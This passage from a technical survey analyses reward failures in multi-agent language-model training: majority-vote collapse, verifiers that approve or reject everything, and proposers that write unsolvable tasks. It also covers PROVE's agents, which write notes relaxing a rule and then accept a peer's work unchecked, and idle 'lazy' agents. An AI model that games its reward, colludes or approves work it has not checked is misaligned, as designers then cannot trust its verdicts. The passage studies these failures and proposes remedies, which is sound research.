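Lin and colleagues instead monitor how often the majority answer to a problem changes from one step to the next. This flip rate, which requires no labels, rises while answers compete and drops before accuracy visibly falls. They reduce or skip updates on problems at risk and give strong minority answers a small reward, which raised average accuracy by 2 to 5 points over plain majority voting in three models. As another remedy, CoVerRL trains a verifier along with the model.

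### Why voting often works anyway

Some evidence also favors agreement rewards. Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, report that majority-vote training improved on the untrained model by an average of 20.4 points across 42 model-benchmark combinations. It is not obvious that a reward would produce such a gain if it only reinforced answers the model already tended to give.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, 2026) offers an explanation for why training on votes can work even when some of them are wrong. Because all questions share the same weights, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question at practical batch sizes. Wrong votes on different questions tend to push the weights in unrelated directions, so they largely cancel across a large batch. In five models, the remaining update pointed in almost the same direction as one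 computed from the true answers. This held at each checkpoint Wilson examined, but small differences can build up, and training on true answers still gave better final results.

An experiment by He and colleagues fits this account. They trained a model only on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became consistently wrong on those problems, but its scores on two separate mathematics competitions improved. In other runs, the model collapsed within 600 steps when trained on random sets of 512 or more problems, but not on sets of 32 or 128.

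The cancellation depends on the errors being unrelated, and late in training they may not be. After the collapse, the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained produced nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Ye and colleagues also saw models converge on one answer across whole batches. When the wrong votes all favour the same answer, they push in the same direction instead of cancelling. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reproduces such a joint collapse in a simplified mathematical model, where sampling noise alone can cause it even if the initial majority is correct on 80% of the problems.

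Majority voting is a reasonable choice for a short run on a small set of questions that the model often gets right. Because a rising agreement reward is not evidence of progress, a longer run needs at least a small labelled validation set from the same kind of task, and a rule to stop training when accuracy on it falls.

### In what sense the samples collude

If 15 of the 16 samples give the same wrong answer, the last sample earns 1 for joining them and 1/16 for giving the correct answer alone. Every unanimous answer is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the group. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a policy can earn the maximum reward by giving one identical response to every question. This is collusion in the loose sense, because the group's rewards rise in a way that harms the designer's interests.

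Calling this collusion is a stretch even in the loose sense, because the samples come from one policy, cannot see each other's answers, and do not decide separately whether to cooperate. It is not collusion in the strict sense either, since the samples do not punish a dissenter. It is more accurate to say that a single model exploits its proxy reward through its samples. Models with separate weights that voted on shared questions would be a better example of agents colluding, but the experiments described here each trained a single model.

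The two roles in *Survive or Collapse* come closer to collusion. A solver that always agrees on wrong answers earns a reward of 1. A grounded proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's accuracy, which is 0 in this case, so the proposer also earns 1. Both roles therefore score highest when the system is useless to the designer. This follows from the reward formulas, but Pu and colleagues did not test whether either role would respond to a change in the other's behaviour. The proposer's reward makes the problem worse because it is highest for tasks that the solver never gets right, including tasks that nobody could solve.

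## Letting one trained agent set or grade another's work

In *Survive or Collapse*, a proposer writes tasks and a solver attempts them. In another common arrangement, a generator writes an answer and a verifier judges it. Developers use both arrangements to train with fewer human labels, and one model often plays both roles. But in either arrangement, an agent can get more reward through its partner's behaviour than by improving its own work.

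### What each role earns

Each of the following reward rules has a weak point. A generator can earn reward from an outside check, such as a program's tests, or from the verifier's judgement. A verifier can earn reward by matching the outside check or by matching labels the agents produced themselves. A proposer's reward usually depends on how often the solver succeeds.

| Role | Reward | What scores well without doing the task |
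|---|---|---|
| Generator | Share of requirements the verifier approves | Any answer, if the verifier approves everything |
| Verifier | Closeness of its score to the real test result | Grading answers so poor that they are easy to judge |
| Verifier | Match with labels from a majority vote | The same verdict every time, if one label is more common |
| Verifier | Match between its verdict and the truth | Accepting work unread, if most work is correct |
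| Proposer | Share of the solver's attempts that fail | Impossible tasks |
| Proposer | Success on some attempts but not on all | Tasks whose answer is random |
| Proposer | Share of the solver's attempts that succeed | Trivial tasks |

The outcomes in the last column follow from the reward rules. Whether training reaches them depends on what the models try and what else they are rewarded for.

### Verifiers that approve everything

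The risk is greatest when the generator's reward comes from the verifier and nothing outside the model checks the verifier. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Soft-SVeRL* by training Command R7B, a small model, to follow instructions with several requirements, such as a word limit or a forbidden word. Another model had turned each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The verifier answered them, and the generator's reward depended on the share of yes answers.

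When the same weights play both roles, training can raise this reward in two ways. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model writes response $y$, and $\rho(y)$ the share of requirements it approves when judging that response. The gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla \sum_y \pi(y)\rho(y) = \sum_y \rho(y)\nabla\pi(y) + \sum_y \pi(y)\nabla\rho(y).$$

The first sum makes highly rated responses more likely. The second, which disappears if the verifier's weights are fixed, makes the verifier more generous towards responses the model already writes. For example, a response that meets two of four requirements earns 0.5 from an accurate verifier. Meeting a third requirement would raise the reward to 0.75, but if the verifier approves all four, the reward rises to 1 without any change to the response. Once the verifier approves every response in a group, all the rewards are equal and the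 generator stops learning.

Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse. They trained the generator and verifier jointly on the verifier's own reward signal, without safeguards. In 400 steps, the model's score on IFEval, a benchmark that checks instruction-following with fixed rules, fell from 73.9% to 55.1%. They say shared weights make the collapse more likely, partly because of the second term of the gradient. The same learned tendencies also shape both what a model writes and how it judges, so it tends to misjudge the responses it tends to write.

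Another of their results suggests the first reason matters more. When the untrained model served as a fixed verifier, the generator scored 73.83% after 200 steps, almost the same as its starting score. The model's poor judgement made the reward useless but did not by itself cause a collapse. The comparison is imperfect because this run was only half as long.

Their remedy has three parts. The verifier votes several times on each checklist item, which makes the reward less noisy. It also trains on examples with known labels and on recent responses where its votes were clear. Finally, when a response fails the checklist as a whole, a penalty discourages yes answers on the items that received at least one yes vote.

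| Version, after 100 steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.89% |
| Labelled examples, three votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77% |
| Penalty weight reduced to 0.1 | 75.56% |
| Recent responses added | 76.27% |
| Eight votes instead of three | 77.02% |

Each change added less than one point on a benchmark of 541 prompts, so the contribution of each is unclear. The runs were also too short to show that the remedy prevents a collapse like the one seen over 400 steps. A separate, fixed verifier with 20 billion parameters did much better, raising the score to 84.20% after 500 steps. A designer who can run one probably has little reason to let the generator grade itself, especially since the self-grading version still needed labelled examples.

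### Verifiers that reject everything

A verifier can also fail in the opposite direction. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to stop majority voting from reinforcing wrong answers. Their model answers a mathematics problem 32 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. The same model then checks up to eight solutions that reached this answer, and the problem stays in training only if more than half of those checks are positive.

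Like the generator, the verifier has no correct answers to learn from. It earns a reward for approving solutions with the majority answer and for rejecting a solution with the rarest answer. The verifier trained on these votes then determines which votes train the generator.

For comparison, Pan and colleagues added majority-vote labels to PAG, an existing method for teaching a model to check and revise its work. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the resulting verifier came to reject almost every solution, right or wrong. The model then tried to revise correct answers, and its final accuracy fell from about 45% to almost zero. Its first-attempt accuracy also collapsed.

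They attribute this to the training data. Solutions that reach the majority answer tend to resemble one another, while other solutions vary widely, so the verifier learned the features of wrong solutions and lost the ability to recognise correct ones. Their own method therefore uses equal numbers of checks with the target verdicts "correct" and "incorrect".

The GRPO formula shows why the numbers matter. Suppose the verifier cannot yet tell good solutions from bad ones and approves each with probability $p$. If $n_+$ checks reward approval and $n_-$ reward rejection, and each set forms its own comparison group, the average push towards approving everything is proportional to

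$$(n_+ - n_-)\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.5$, four checks that reward approval and twelve that reward rejection give −4, a strong push towards rejecting everything. With eight of each, the result is zero, so the verifier can gain only by learning to tell the solutions apart. Balancing the checks does not help a verifier that already rejects everything, because at $p = 0$ every reward within a set is the same and neither set provides a signal.

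The experiment does not isolate the effect of balance, because the version that collapsed used PPO, while CoVerRL used GRPO and differed in other ways. The paper's ablations on Qwen3-1.7B-Base remove other components. Removing the filter lowered first-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 from 69.0% to 67.1%. Freezing the verifier lowered it to 64.6%, slightly below the 65.1% from plain majority voting. Training the verifier therefore seems to matter more than the filter.

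During training, the share of incorrect samples that the verifier filtered out rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, so it still missed just over half of them. It also discarded about 5% of the correct samples. When the verifier approves a wrong majority answer, both roles still receive their full reward, because neither role's reward depends on the true answer.

### Safe scores and empty solutions

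Real test results solve only part of the problem. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to write programs and compare pairs of them. The generator earned 1 if its program passed every test and 0 otherwise. The verifier scored both programs in a pair, and its reward depended on how close its scores were to the test results, so neither role's reward came from the other's opinion.

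If the verifier gives a program a score $v$ between 0 and 1, and $y$ is the test result, a simple reward would be $1 - |v - y|$. Singh and colleagues warn that a verifier trained this way learns to score everything around 0.5, so that it is never badly wrong. They therefore give no reward for a score more than 0.2 away from the truth:

$$r = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} \mathbb{1}\big(|v_i - y_i| \le 0.2\big)\,\big(1 - |v_i - y_i|\big)$$

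The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a verifier gives 0.9 to a correct program and 0.3 to an incorrect one. The simple rule would give a reward of 0.8, but this one gives only 0.45 because the second score is not low enough.

The simple rule is risky mainly because it gives the verifier little reason to commit to a high or low score. If a program has a 60% chance of being correct, a score of 0.5 earns 0.5 on average and a score of 1 earns 0.6. If the chance is 50%, every score earns the same. A middle score therefore never earns more on average than the best alternative, but the rule may not move an uncertain verifier away from one. With the threshold, a middle score earns nothing, while a score of 1 still earns an average of 0.6 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

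The other failure Singh and colleagues describe is the empty-solution loop. If the verifier trains on pairs of incorrect programs, the generator may start to produce empty or obviously wrong ones. The verifier then earns a high reward because these are easy to identify. To prevent this, they train the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program.

They describe this as collusion between the generator and verifier, but the reward formulas do not fully explain how it would happen. The generator earns nothing for an empty program, and the objective does not count the verifier's reward toward the generator's output. Shared weights are a more likely cause, since updates that help the verifier can also change what the model writes as generator. Once every program in a group fails, the generator's rewards are equal and give no signal for correcting it. The two roles would then be in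 a degenerate equilibrium, even though neither was rewarded for cooperating with the other.

Because the pairing rule puts at least one correct program in every pair, a verifier that gives every program the top score earns 1 on pairs with two correct programs and 0.5 on mixed pairs, which have only one. An accurate verifier earns more on mixed pairs, but its overall lead shrinks as the generator improves and these pairs become rarer.

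The evidence for the two rules is limited. Singh and colleagues state in an appendix that without the threshold, solution quality collapsed in a version that scored one program at a time, but they give no figures for this or for the pairing rule. They compare the whole method with ordinary training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using eight rollouts per problem for both. The new method split its rollouts equally between writing and checking, and it increased the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points on three programming benchmarks. This shows that joint training can work with real tests, but it doesn't show which safeguard made training stable.

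### Proposers that write impossible tasks

Proposers have a similar problem, because the easiest way to write a hard task is to write one that nobody can solve. Suppose a solver attempts each task eight times and the proposer's reward is the share of attempts that fail. A fair but difficult task solved twice earns 0.75, while a task without a correct answer earns 1, so GRPO would reinforce writing the unsolvable task.

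Rewarding the proposer when the solver succeeds has the opposite effect, because trivial tasks then earn the most. As a compromise, *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) rewards the proposer when a problem is neither too easy nor too hard. In its version without known answers, the solver is rewarded for matching the majority answer, so the system measures difficulty by agreement rather than correctness.

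This kind of rule removes the reward for proposing impossible tasks but still rewards random ones. If the solver must predict a coin flip, with a new flip for each attempt, it will succeed on some but not all of eight attempts more than 99% of the time. The proposer would then earn the full reward nearly every time, and the solver would never improve.

The designer needs to check that each task is valid. *Search Self-play* (2025) trains one model both to write questions that require a search engine, as the proposer, and to answer them, as the solver. It keeps a question only if the model can answer it correctly when given all the documents the proposer found while writing it. This removes questions that the proposer's evidence does not support, while the solver still has to find the evidence itself.

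The filter in *Survive or Collapse* ran each program twice and required the outputs to match. A program that prints a random 0 or 1 would pass half the time. With ten runs, it would pass only about once in 500 attempts, but the check would take five times as much compute. A designer can also record how often tasks fail the check, since a rising failure rate would be an early sign that the proposer is exploiting its reward.

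### Strictly opposed rewards

Another approach is to give the two roles opposite rewards, so that they cannot both gain from cooperating. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one model alternates between the roles of attacker and defender. The attacker writes prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and the defender responds to them. A separate reward model determines the outcome. In a zero-sum version of such a game, the attacker earns $r$ and the defender earns $-r$.

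The attacker and defender cannot collude to increase both their rewards, because the rewards always add up to zero. If the attacker deliberately weakened its attacks, it would lose exactly what the defender gained.

Training an attacker against a defender can still produce a useless result. A defender that refuses every request will rarely say anything harmful, so the designer also has to include ordinary requests that it loses reward for refusing. Either role can also exploit errors in the reward model without the other's help. And if one role wins every rollout, each role's rewards are equal across its comparison group, so both stop learning.

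Proposers and solvers can also have opposed rewards. If the solver earns its success rate and the proposer earns 1 minus that rate, their rewards always add up to 1. This protects against cooperation, but the proposer can still earn the maximum reward by setting impossible tasks.

The protection also depends on both rewards using the same check. In *Survive or Collapse*, the rewards for the grounded proposer and the agreement-rewarded solver used different checks, so both agents could earn the maximum from wrong answers even though they looked like opponents.

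### Accepting a peer's work without checking it

In the examples so far, the reward failed during training. Two agents can also learn to approve each other's work during a long interaction, without any change to their weights. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) started from such a case, in an environment that Shi and colleagues had built.

Two copies of Qwen3.6-27B work together for ten episodes. In every episode, each agent completes its own task, exchanges five rounds of messages with its peer, and then accepts or rejects the peer's work. The rule is to accept only after receiving the complete log of the peer's tool calls. A log is usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but the messages have room for only about 1,000. The complete log therefore never arrives, and an agent that follows the rule has to reject the work.

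The agents' feedback favours breaking the rule by accepting a peer's work unseen. An agent earns 10 points if it correctly judges whether the work is right. If the work is right with probability $p$, accepting it unseen earns $10p$ on average and rejecting it unseen earns $10(1-p)$, so accepting is better whenever the peer is right more than half the time. The agents solved about 87% of their tasks, so accepting earned about 8.7 points on average and rejecting about 1.3.

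Each agent writes a private note after every episode and keeps it for later episodes. In the first episode, the untrained agents never accepted without the log. After they learned that their rejections had been "wrong", they wrote notes relaxing the rule and then began to accept. Over ten episodes, both agents accepted without the log in 65.0% of episodes, a figure Luo and colleagues call the collusion rate. This behaviour came from feedback in the agents' context, so it does not show that GRPO teaches agents to collude.

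More capable models were not reliably better. In the original study's recordings of ten models on the same task sequences, the rate ranged from 14.0% to 85.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks and had a rate of 82.0%. The incentive also gives no reason to expect more capable models to do better, because a careful reviewer receives a poor score more often when its peer is right more often.

#### Why a larger penalty is not enough

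An obvious remedy is to punish agents for accepting bad work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong rejection earns −1, and accepting incorrect work earns $-(1+\lambda)$. Luo and colleagues show that accepting without evidence still earns more on average if

$$\lambda < \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

The penalty $\lambda$ must exceed about 11 at $p = 0.87$, 36 at $p = 0.95$, and 196 at $p = 0.99$, so a penalty that works early in training can stop working as the agents improve.

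PROVE instead rewards a verdict according to the evidence behind it:

| What the reviewer received | Reward for accepting | Reward for rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log, peer's work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log, peer's work incorrect | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, an agent always gets a higher reward for rejecting than for accepting, however often its peer is right. Obtaining the log and judging it correctly gets an even higher reward, so rejecting everything is not the best strategy. A program checks whether the log arrived by comparing it with the messages. Only the reward used for weight updates changes, and the agents still see the old, misleading feedback during training.

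#### Crediting each verdict separately

The comparison group also matters here. Suppose that in three of four rollouts an agent accepts without the log only in the third episode, and that in the fourth rollout it does so in the second and third episodes. The totals are −1, −1, −1 and −2. If training compares only the totals, the first three rollouts get positive advantages, and training reinforces everything in them, including the improper acceptances.

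PROVE compares each verdict with those the same agent gave in the same episode of the other rollouts. The acceptance in the second episode gets a negative advantage, and the three rejections get positive ones. In the third episode, the agent broke the rule in all four rollouts, so all four advantages are zero. The method therefore still needs some rollouts in which the agent follows the rule.

Each message receives the average reward of the two agents' verdicts, because messages determine what evidence both agents have. A private note receives the reward of its writer's next verdict. Calls an agent makes while solving its own task receive +1 if its answer is correct and −1 if it is not.

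#### What training changed

Luo and colleagues trained the model on 192 interactions of six episodes each and tested it on ten new task sequences. Over ten episodes, the collusion rate fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. The share of individual verdicts that accepted work without the log fell from 72.5% to 5.5%. Task success barely changed, from 87.0% before training to 86.5% after.

The trained agents still received feedback that their rejections were wrong, and more often than the untrained agents did, because they rejected more often. After such feedback, they wrote a note relaxing the rule in 32% of cases, compared with 78% for the untrained agents. They accepted without the log in the next episode after 9% of those notes, compared with 72% for the untrained agents. The percentages are approximate because the notes were identified by keywords.

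The ablation removed the reward for the agents' own tasks. After four updates, the ablated version colluded at a rate of 25.0% over six episodes, compared with 8.3% for the full method and 43.3% before training. Its task success was 80.8%, compared with 86.7% for the full method. Training a model as a reviewer can therefore make it worse at its own tasks if nothing rewards them. Luo and colleagues did not train a version on the original feedback, so only the formula supports the prediction that GRPO would strengthen collusion in that case.

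They also paired a trained agent with an untrained one. The trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, so it did not need a trained partner to follow the rule. The untrained agent accepted in 69.0% of its verdicts, about as often as with an untrained partner, even though its new partner kept rejecting its work. If the agents had been enforcing a bargain, the untrained agent should have responded by rejecting more. Collusion here seems to be two agents separately following the same incentive, so it is collusion only in the loose sense.

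The improvement was smaller when the messages were long enough to carry the log. The trained agents accepted work in 92.3% of cases after the complete log arrived, so they had not simply learned to reject. But acceptances without a complete log still made up 33.0% of all verdicts, down from 47.5% before training. Part of that share comes from the strict check, which does not recognise a log copied with different formatting. Under a looser check that compared only letters and digits, the share was 21.0%, down from 35.0%.

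The trained behaviour also held when the researchers reworded the rule or changed the message limit, but all the tests used the same environment. The method needs a rule based on evidence that a program can check, such as accepting code only after its tests have passed. It also needs a record that the agents cannot alter, such as signed tool outputs, because otherwise an agent could earn the reward by forging the evidence. If it takes judgement to decide whether the evidence is good enough, the designer would need another verifier, which would have the same problems as the first.

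## Keeping every agent at work

An agent can end up idle if training compares co-players within a rollout, or if a verifier earns more by judging empty solutions. Two other common causes are giving every agent the team's outcome as its reward, so that an idle agent earns as much as the partner that did the work, and letting a team earn most of the reward without doing the task.

### When one agent does all the work

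ReMA, a method that Wan and colleagues published in 2025, splits mathematical reasoning between a planner, which decides what to do next, and a reasoner, which carries it out. They take turns until the planner ends the conversation and the reasoner gives the final answer. Both roles use the same model weights with different prompts. The reward depends only on the final answer, and the trainer gives every turn in a rollout the same group-relative advantage.

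*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that ReMA often produced a "lazy" reasoner. In one example, the team had to count the ways to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". The planner did the calculation itself and got 7!/2!, or 2520, because it overlooked the second E. The reasoner sent a blank reply, the planner ended the conversation, and the reasoner then answered 2520 instead of the correct 1260. The agents failed to work as a team, but they did not collude, because neither gained from the wrong answer.

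Under a shared reward, a blank reply gets full credit when the planner succeeds alone and full blame when the planner fails. If the reply made no difference to the result, the credit and blame cancel out on average. The shared reward by itself therefore doesn't favour idling, and it stops favouring work only when the work no longer affects the outcome.

An invented example shows how a team can get to that point. The planner either delegates the calculation or does it alone, and the reasoner either works or idles. The team's success rates are:

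| | Reasoner works | Reasoner idles |
|---|---|---|
| Planner delegates | 80% | 10% |
| Planner works alone | 70% | 70% |

Delegating beats working alone only if the reasoner works in more than 86% of rollouts. Below that rate, training teaches the planner to work alone. As the planner delegates less, the reasoner's effort matters less, until even a small bonus for short replies would teach the reasoner to send blank ones. Neither agent could then improve the result by changing alone, although the team could reach 80% if both changed. While the planner still delegates, training also encourages the reasoner to work, so the outcome depends on which agent changes first.

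### Measuring an agent's influence

Zhang and colleagues measured laziness by blocking the model's attention to everything an agent wrote in one step and calculating how much this changed the model's predictions for the next step. They quantified the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the predictions barely change, the step had little influence.

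Before training, both roles had substantial influence. During ReMA training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero, while the planner's grew. One would expect this from the example above, although Zhang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

The measure is limited evidence of useful work, because a wrong claim that the partner adopts has a large influence, while a correct check that confirms the plan may have very little. The blank replies and copied text that Zhang and colleagues found are more direct evidence that the reasoner was idle.

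The effect on accuracy is less clear. On MATH-500, the untrained team scored 75.0% and the ReMA team 74.4%, a difference of three problems. Prompts that told the agents to avoid trivial replies raised the score to 75.6%, and the full remedy raised it to 78.4%. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, used ReMA's shared reward with the same base model and saw a small gain, from 74.4% to 75.4%.

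A comparison with a single agent gives stronger evidence of a problem. ReMA raised the 7-billion-parameter team's average score over seven benchmarks from 50.2% to 52.0%, but a single agent trained with ordinary GRPO reached 55.1%. The second agent therefore seems to have hindered training.

The ReMA team's training reward collapsed to zero after about 150 steps. A team of 3-billion-parameter models collapsed after 20 steps, even on an easier set of problems. An idle reasoner cannot fully explain this, because a planner that does all the work should still solve some problems. Unstable gradients, which Feng and colleagues found in other teams, may also be a cause.

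### Does averaging over turns make agents lazy?

Zhang and colleagues blame a detail of ReMA's training objective. It divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the rollout, $T$, so that long conversations do not dominate the update. If $Z_t$ is the gradient from turn $t$ before this division, its contribution is

$$g_t = \frac{Z_t}{T}.$$

Their theorem compares a short and a long continuation of the same conversation, with $T_S$ and $T_L$ turns and equal final rewards. The short one contributes the larger gradient at turn $t$ if

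$$\frac{\lVert Z_t^L \rVert}{\lVert Z_t^S \rVert} < \frac{T_L}{T_S}.$$

Each turn has a weight of 0.5 in a two-turn success and 0.25 in a four-turn one. If the gradients are equally large before this division, training reinforces each turn of the shorter success twice as strongly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that dividing by the number of turns favours lazy agents, because their conversations tend to be short.

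They add that the short rollout is also "penalized less" when both advantages are negative. This appears to contradict the theorem, which concerns the gradient's size, not its sign. With an advantage of −1, each turn of the short failure gets −0.5 and each turn of the long failure gets −0.25. Training therefore discourages short failures more strongly than long ones, just as it reinforces short successes more strongly.

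The net effect depends on how often each kind of conversation succeeds. Suppose an agent chooses a lazy reply with probability $q$, which leads to two turns and succeeds with probability $p_S$. Otherwise it chooses a working reply, which leads to four turns and succeeds with probability $p_L$. If the trainer subtracts the average reward, the average push towards the lazy reply is proportional to

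$$q(1-q)(p_S-p_L)\left(\frac{1-q}{2}+\frac{q}{4}\right).$$

The last factor is always positive, so the division changes the size of the push but not its direction. Training favours the lazy reply only if it succeeds more often than the other reply. If both succeed equally often, the average push is zero.

Dividing by the number of turns can create a bias when successful and failed conversations differ in length. Suppose a reply succeeds half the time, the same as the group's average. If its successes take two turns and its failures take four, the average push towards it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25, or +0.0625. If the lengths are swapped, the push is −0.0625.

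Zhang and colleagues show that lazy rollouts had fewer turns during the first 20 training steps, but they do not show how often these rollouts succeeded or whether the successful ones were shorter than the failed ones. The theorem and the turn counts therefore do not establish that the division caused the laziness. The division may have contributed, and it may also have sped up the growth of a preference for blank replies that had another cause.

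### A reward for a table where nobody eats

A whole team can also be idle if its agents are rewarded for avoiding trouble. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) studies a classic resource-sharing puzzle. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone holds one fork and waits for the other, the table is deadlocked.

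Copies of one model played all the philosophers. On each turn, a philosopher could pick up or put down a fork, eat, or wait by using a tool called "think". An episode lasted five rounds unless a deadlock ended it early. The reward for the whole table was

$$r = 1.0\,D + 0.5\,\frac{M}{TN} - 0.3\,V - 0.1\,W.$$

Here $D$ is 1 if there was no deadlock and 0 otherwise, $M$ is the number of meals, $T$ the number of rounds, and $N$ the number of philosophers. $V$ is the variance of the meal counts, which penalises unequal shares, and $W$ is the fraction of actions spent waiting.

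With five philosophers, Mistral-Small 24B earned an average reward of 0.827 without eating a single meal, because it avoided deadlock in 83.3% of episodes and lost almost no reward for waiting. Gemini 3.1 Pro ate about 2.2 meals per episode but earned only 0.676 because it deadlocked more often. In a smaller experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B earned the full 1.0 in all nine settings because the software could not read its output as tool calls, so it never acted.

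The reward formula even discourages the first few meals. The table below gives the reward for five philosophers and five rounds when some philosophers eat once, nobody uses the waiting tool and there is no deadlock. It uses the population variance, which divides by the number of philosophers. The paper's average penalties fit this version and rule out the sample variance, which divides by one less. The last two columns show possible changes to the no-deadlock bonus.

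| Philosophers who eat once | Original reward | Bonus only if someone eats | Bonus times share who eat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.972 | 0.972 | 0.172 |
| 2 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 0.368 |
| 3 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.588 |
| 4 | 1.032 | 1.032 | 0.832 |
| 5 | 1.100 | 1.100 | 1.100 |

Under the original reward, the first meal adds 0.020 for throughput but subtracts 0.048 for inequality. At least four philosophers must eat before the reward exceeds what the table would get for doing nothing. Each meal takes at least three turns, so getting four philosophers to eat within five rounds requires close coordination. If the episodes in a group of rollouts differed only in that some had one meal and others had none, GRPO would reinforce the episodes without meals.

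The results of the four closed-source models show the same problem. Each model's average penalty for unequal meals was larger than its average reward for eating. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, gained about 0.053 for its meals and lost about 0.063 because they were unequally shared.

A table where nobody eats and nobody deadlocks could thus be a degenerate equilibrium, but the model trained on this reward did not reach it. Hasan and BusiReddyGari trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO for 16 steps, using two groups of three episodes per step. Its deadlock rate was 86.7% before training and 90.0% afterwards, and meals per episode fell from about 0.5 to 0.2. Its average reward went from 0.128 to 0.092, which was not a statistically significant change.

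Hasan and BusiReddyGari do not claim that the reward caused this behaviour, and a single short run could not show that it did. The study shows that the reward gives inactivity a high score, but not that GRPO teaches agents to be inactive. Mistral-Small had received no training on this reward. The first version of the study had a more sweeping title, *GRPO Does Not Close the Multi-Agent Coordination Gap* (2026).

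One possible reason for the deadlocks is that, at the untrained model's deadlock rate, about 65% of three-episode groups would consist entirely of deadlocks. Within such a group, the no-deadlock term is always 0, so only the smaller terms can make the rewards differ. These terms penalise waiting, which the tool's description recommends as a way to avoid deadlock, and usually penalise a first meal too. Training on these groups could therefore discourage useful behaviour. The study does not test this explanation.

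### Removing the turn average and paying for influence

Zhang and colleagues' full remedy, Dr. MAMR, changes ReMA by dropping the division by the number of turns, rewarding influential steps, and letting the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again. Each step's advantage is the usual outcome advantage plus 0.1 times a normalised influence score and 0.1 times a normalised restart score.

Each rollout contains only one continuation of each step, so an influence score based on a single rollout could depend heavily on the exact wording. The method therefore averages the scores of steps with similar meanings from different rollouts. If hiding the reasoner's earlier replies makes the final answer more likely, a restart earns +1 when that answer is correct and −1 when it is wrong. If hiding them makes the answer less likely, the scores are reversed.

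The ablations removed one change at a time from the 7-billion-parameter version:

| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 20.00% | 62.50% | 65.20% | 52.34% |
| Keeps the turn average | 13.33% | 55.00% | 63.64% | 47.85% |
| No influence score | 13.33% | 52.50% | 63.38% | 45.31% |
| No restarts | 16.67% | 57.50% | 63.90% | 50.58% |

The influence score appears to help most, since average accuracy falls by 6.4 points without it. Keeping the turn average lowers accuracy by 5.1 points, and removing restarts lowers it by 2.8. But the results on AIME24 differ by at most two of 30 problems. The ablations also measure accuracy, not laziness, and no version removes only the turn average.

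Removing the average is the safest of these changes, because it adds no reward that an agent can exploit. It also means that extra turns carry no penalty, so a team can pad its conversations as long as this does not reduce its success rate. If a designer then adds a penalty for length, blank replies could become attractive again. The change also gives the other agents no reason to work when the planner can do everything alone.

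An influence reward is easier to exploit. A reasoner could change its partner's next step a lot without helping to solve the problem, either by making confident false claims or by introducing odd phrases that its partner repeats. The outcome reward penalizes false claims that cause failures. But when the rollouts in a group all fail or all succeed, only the influence and restart scores affect the update.

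The printed formula for the influence score also seems to have the wrong sign. It takes the log-probability of the next step with the step being scored hidden, then subtracts the log-probability of the next step given the full conversation. A step that made the next one more likely would therefore get a negative score, and the method would reward agents for having little influence. This is probably an error in the paper, since the reasoner's influence rose during training with Dr. MAMR, but anyone implementing the method should still check the sign.

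Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring each turn of ReMA with a separate model trained to judge mathematical steps. Training collapsed after 30 steps, which they attribute to the agents exploiting the scoring model. Another possible cause is that their formula adds the score to the ratio of new to old probabilities, which training then clips, instead of to the advantage. With a typical clipping band of 0.2, a score above 0.2 would stop training from reinforcing a successful turn but would still let it discourage a failed one. If the code follows the formula, the experiment is weak evidence about whether scoring each turn can prevent laziness.

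### Paying for contribution

Another approach is to ask how the team would have done without a particular agent. Li and colleagues train a Thinker, which writes out some reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and gives the answer. In their method, CCPO, the Thinker's basic reward is

$$\Delta = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{without}},$$

where $R_{\text{joint}}$ is the team's reward and $R_{\text{without}}$ is the reward when the Solver answers alone. If rewards are 0 or 1, the Thinker gets +1 for rescuing a Solver that would have failed, and −1 for misleading one that would have succeeded. If it made no difference, it gets 0. The same comparison is impossible for the Solver, because without it there is no answer, so the Solver gets a reward that combines the team's result and its own.

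Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the reward from the Solver's separate attempt leaves the average gradient unchanged. That attempt does not depend on what the Thinker wrote, so its reward serves only as a baseline. A redundant Thinker gets 0 before any group comparison, rather than a penalty. If its work could not have changed the answer, CCPO gives it no more incentive to work than a shared reward does.

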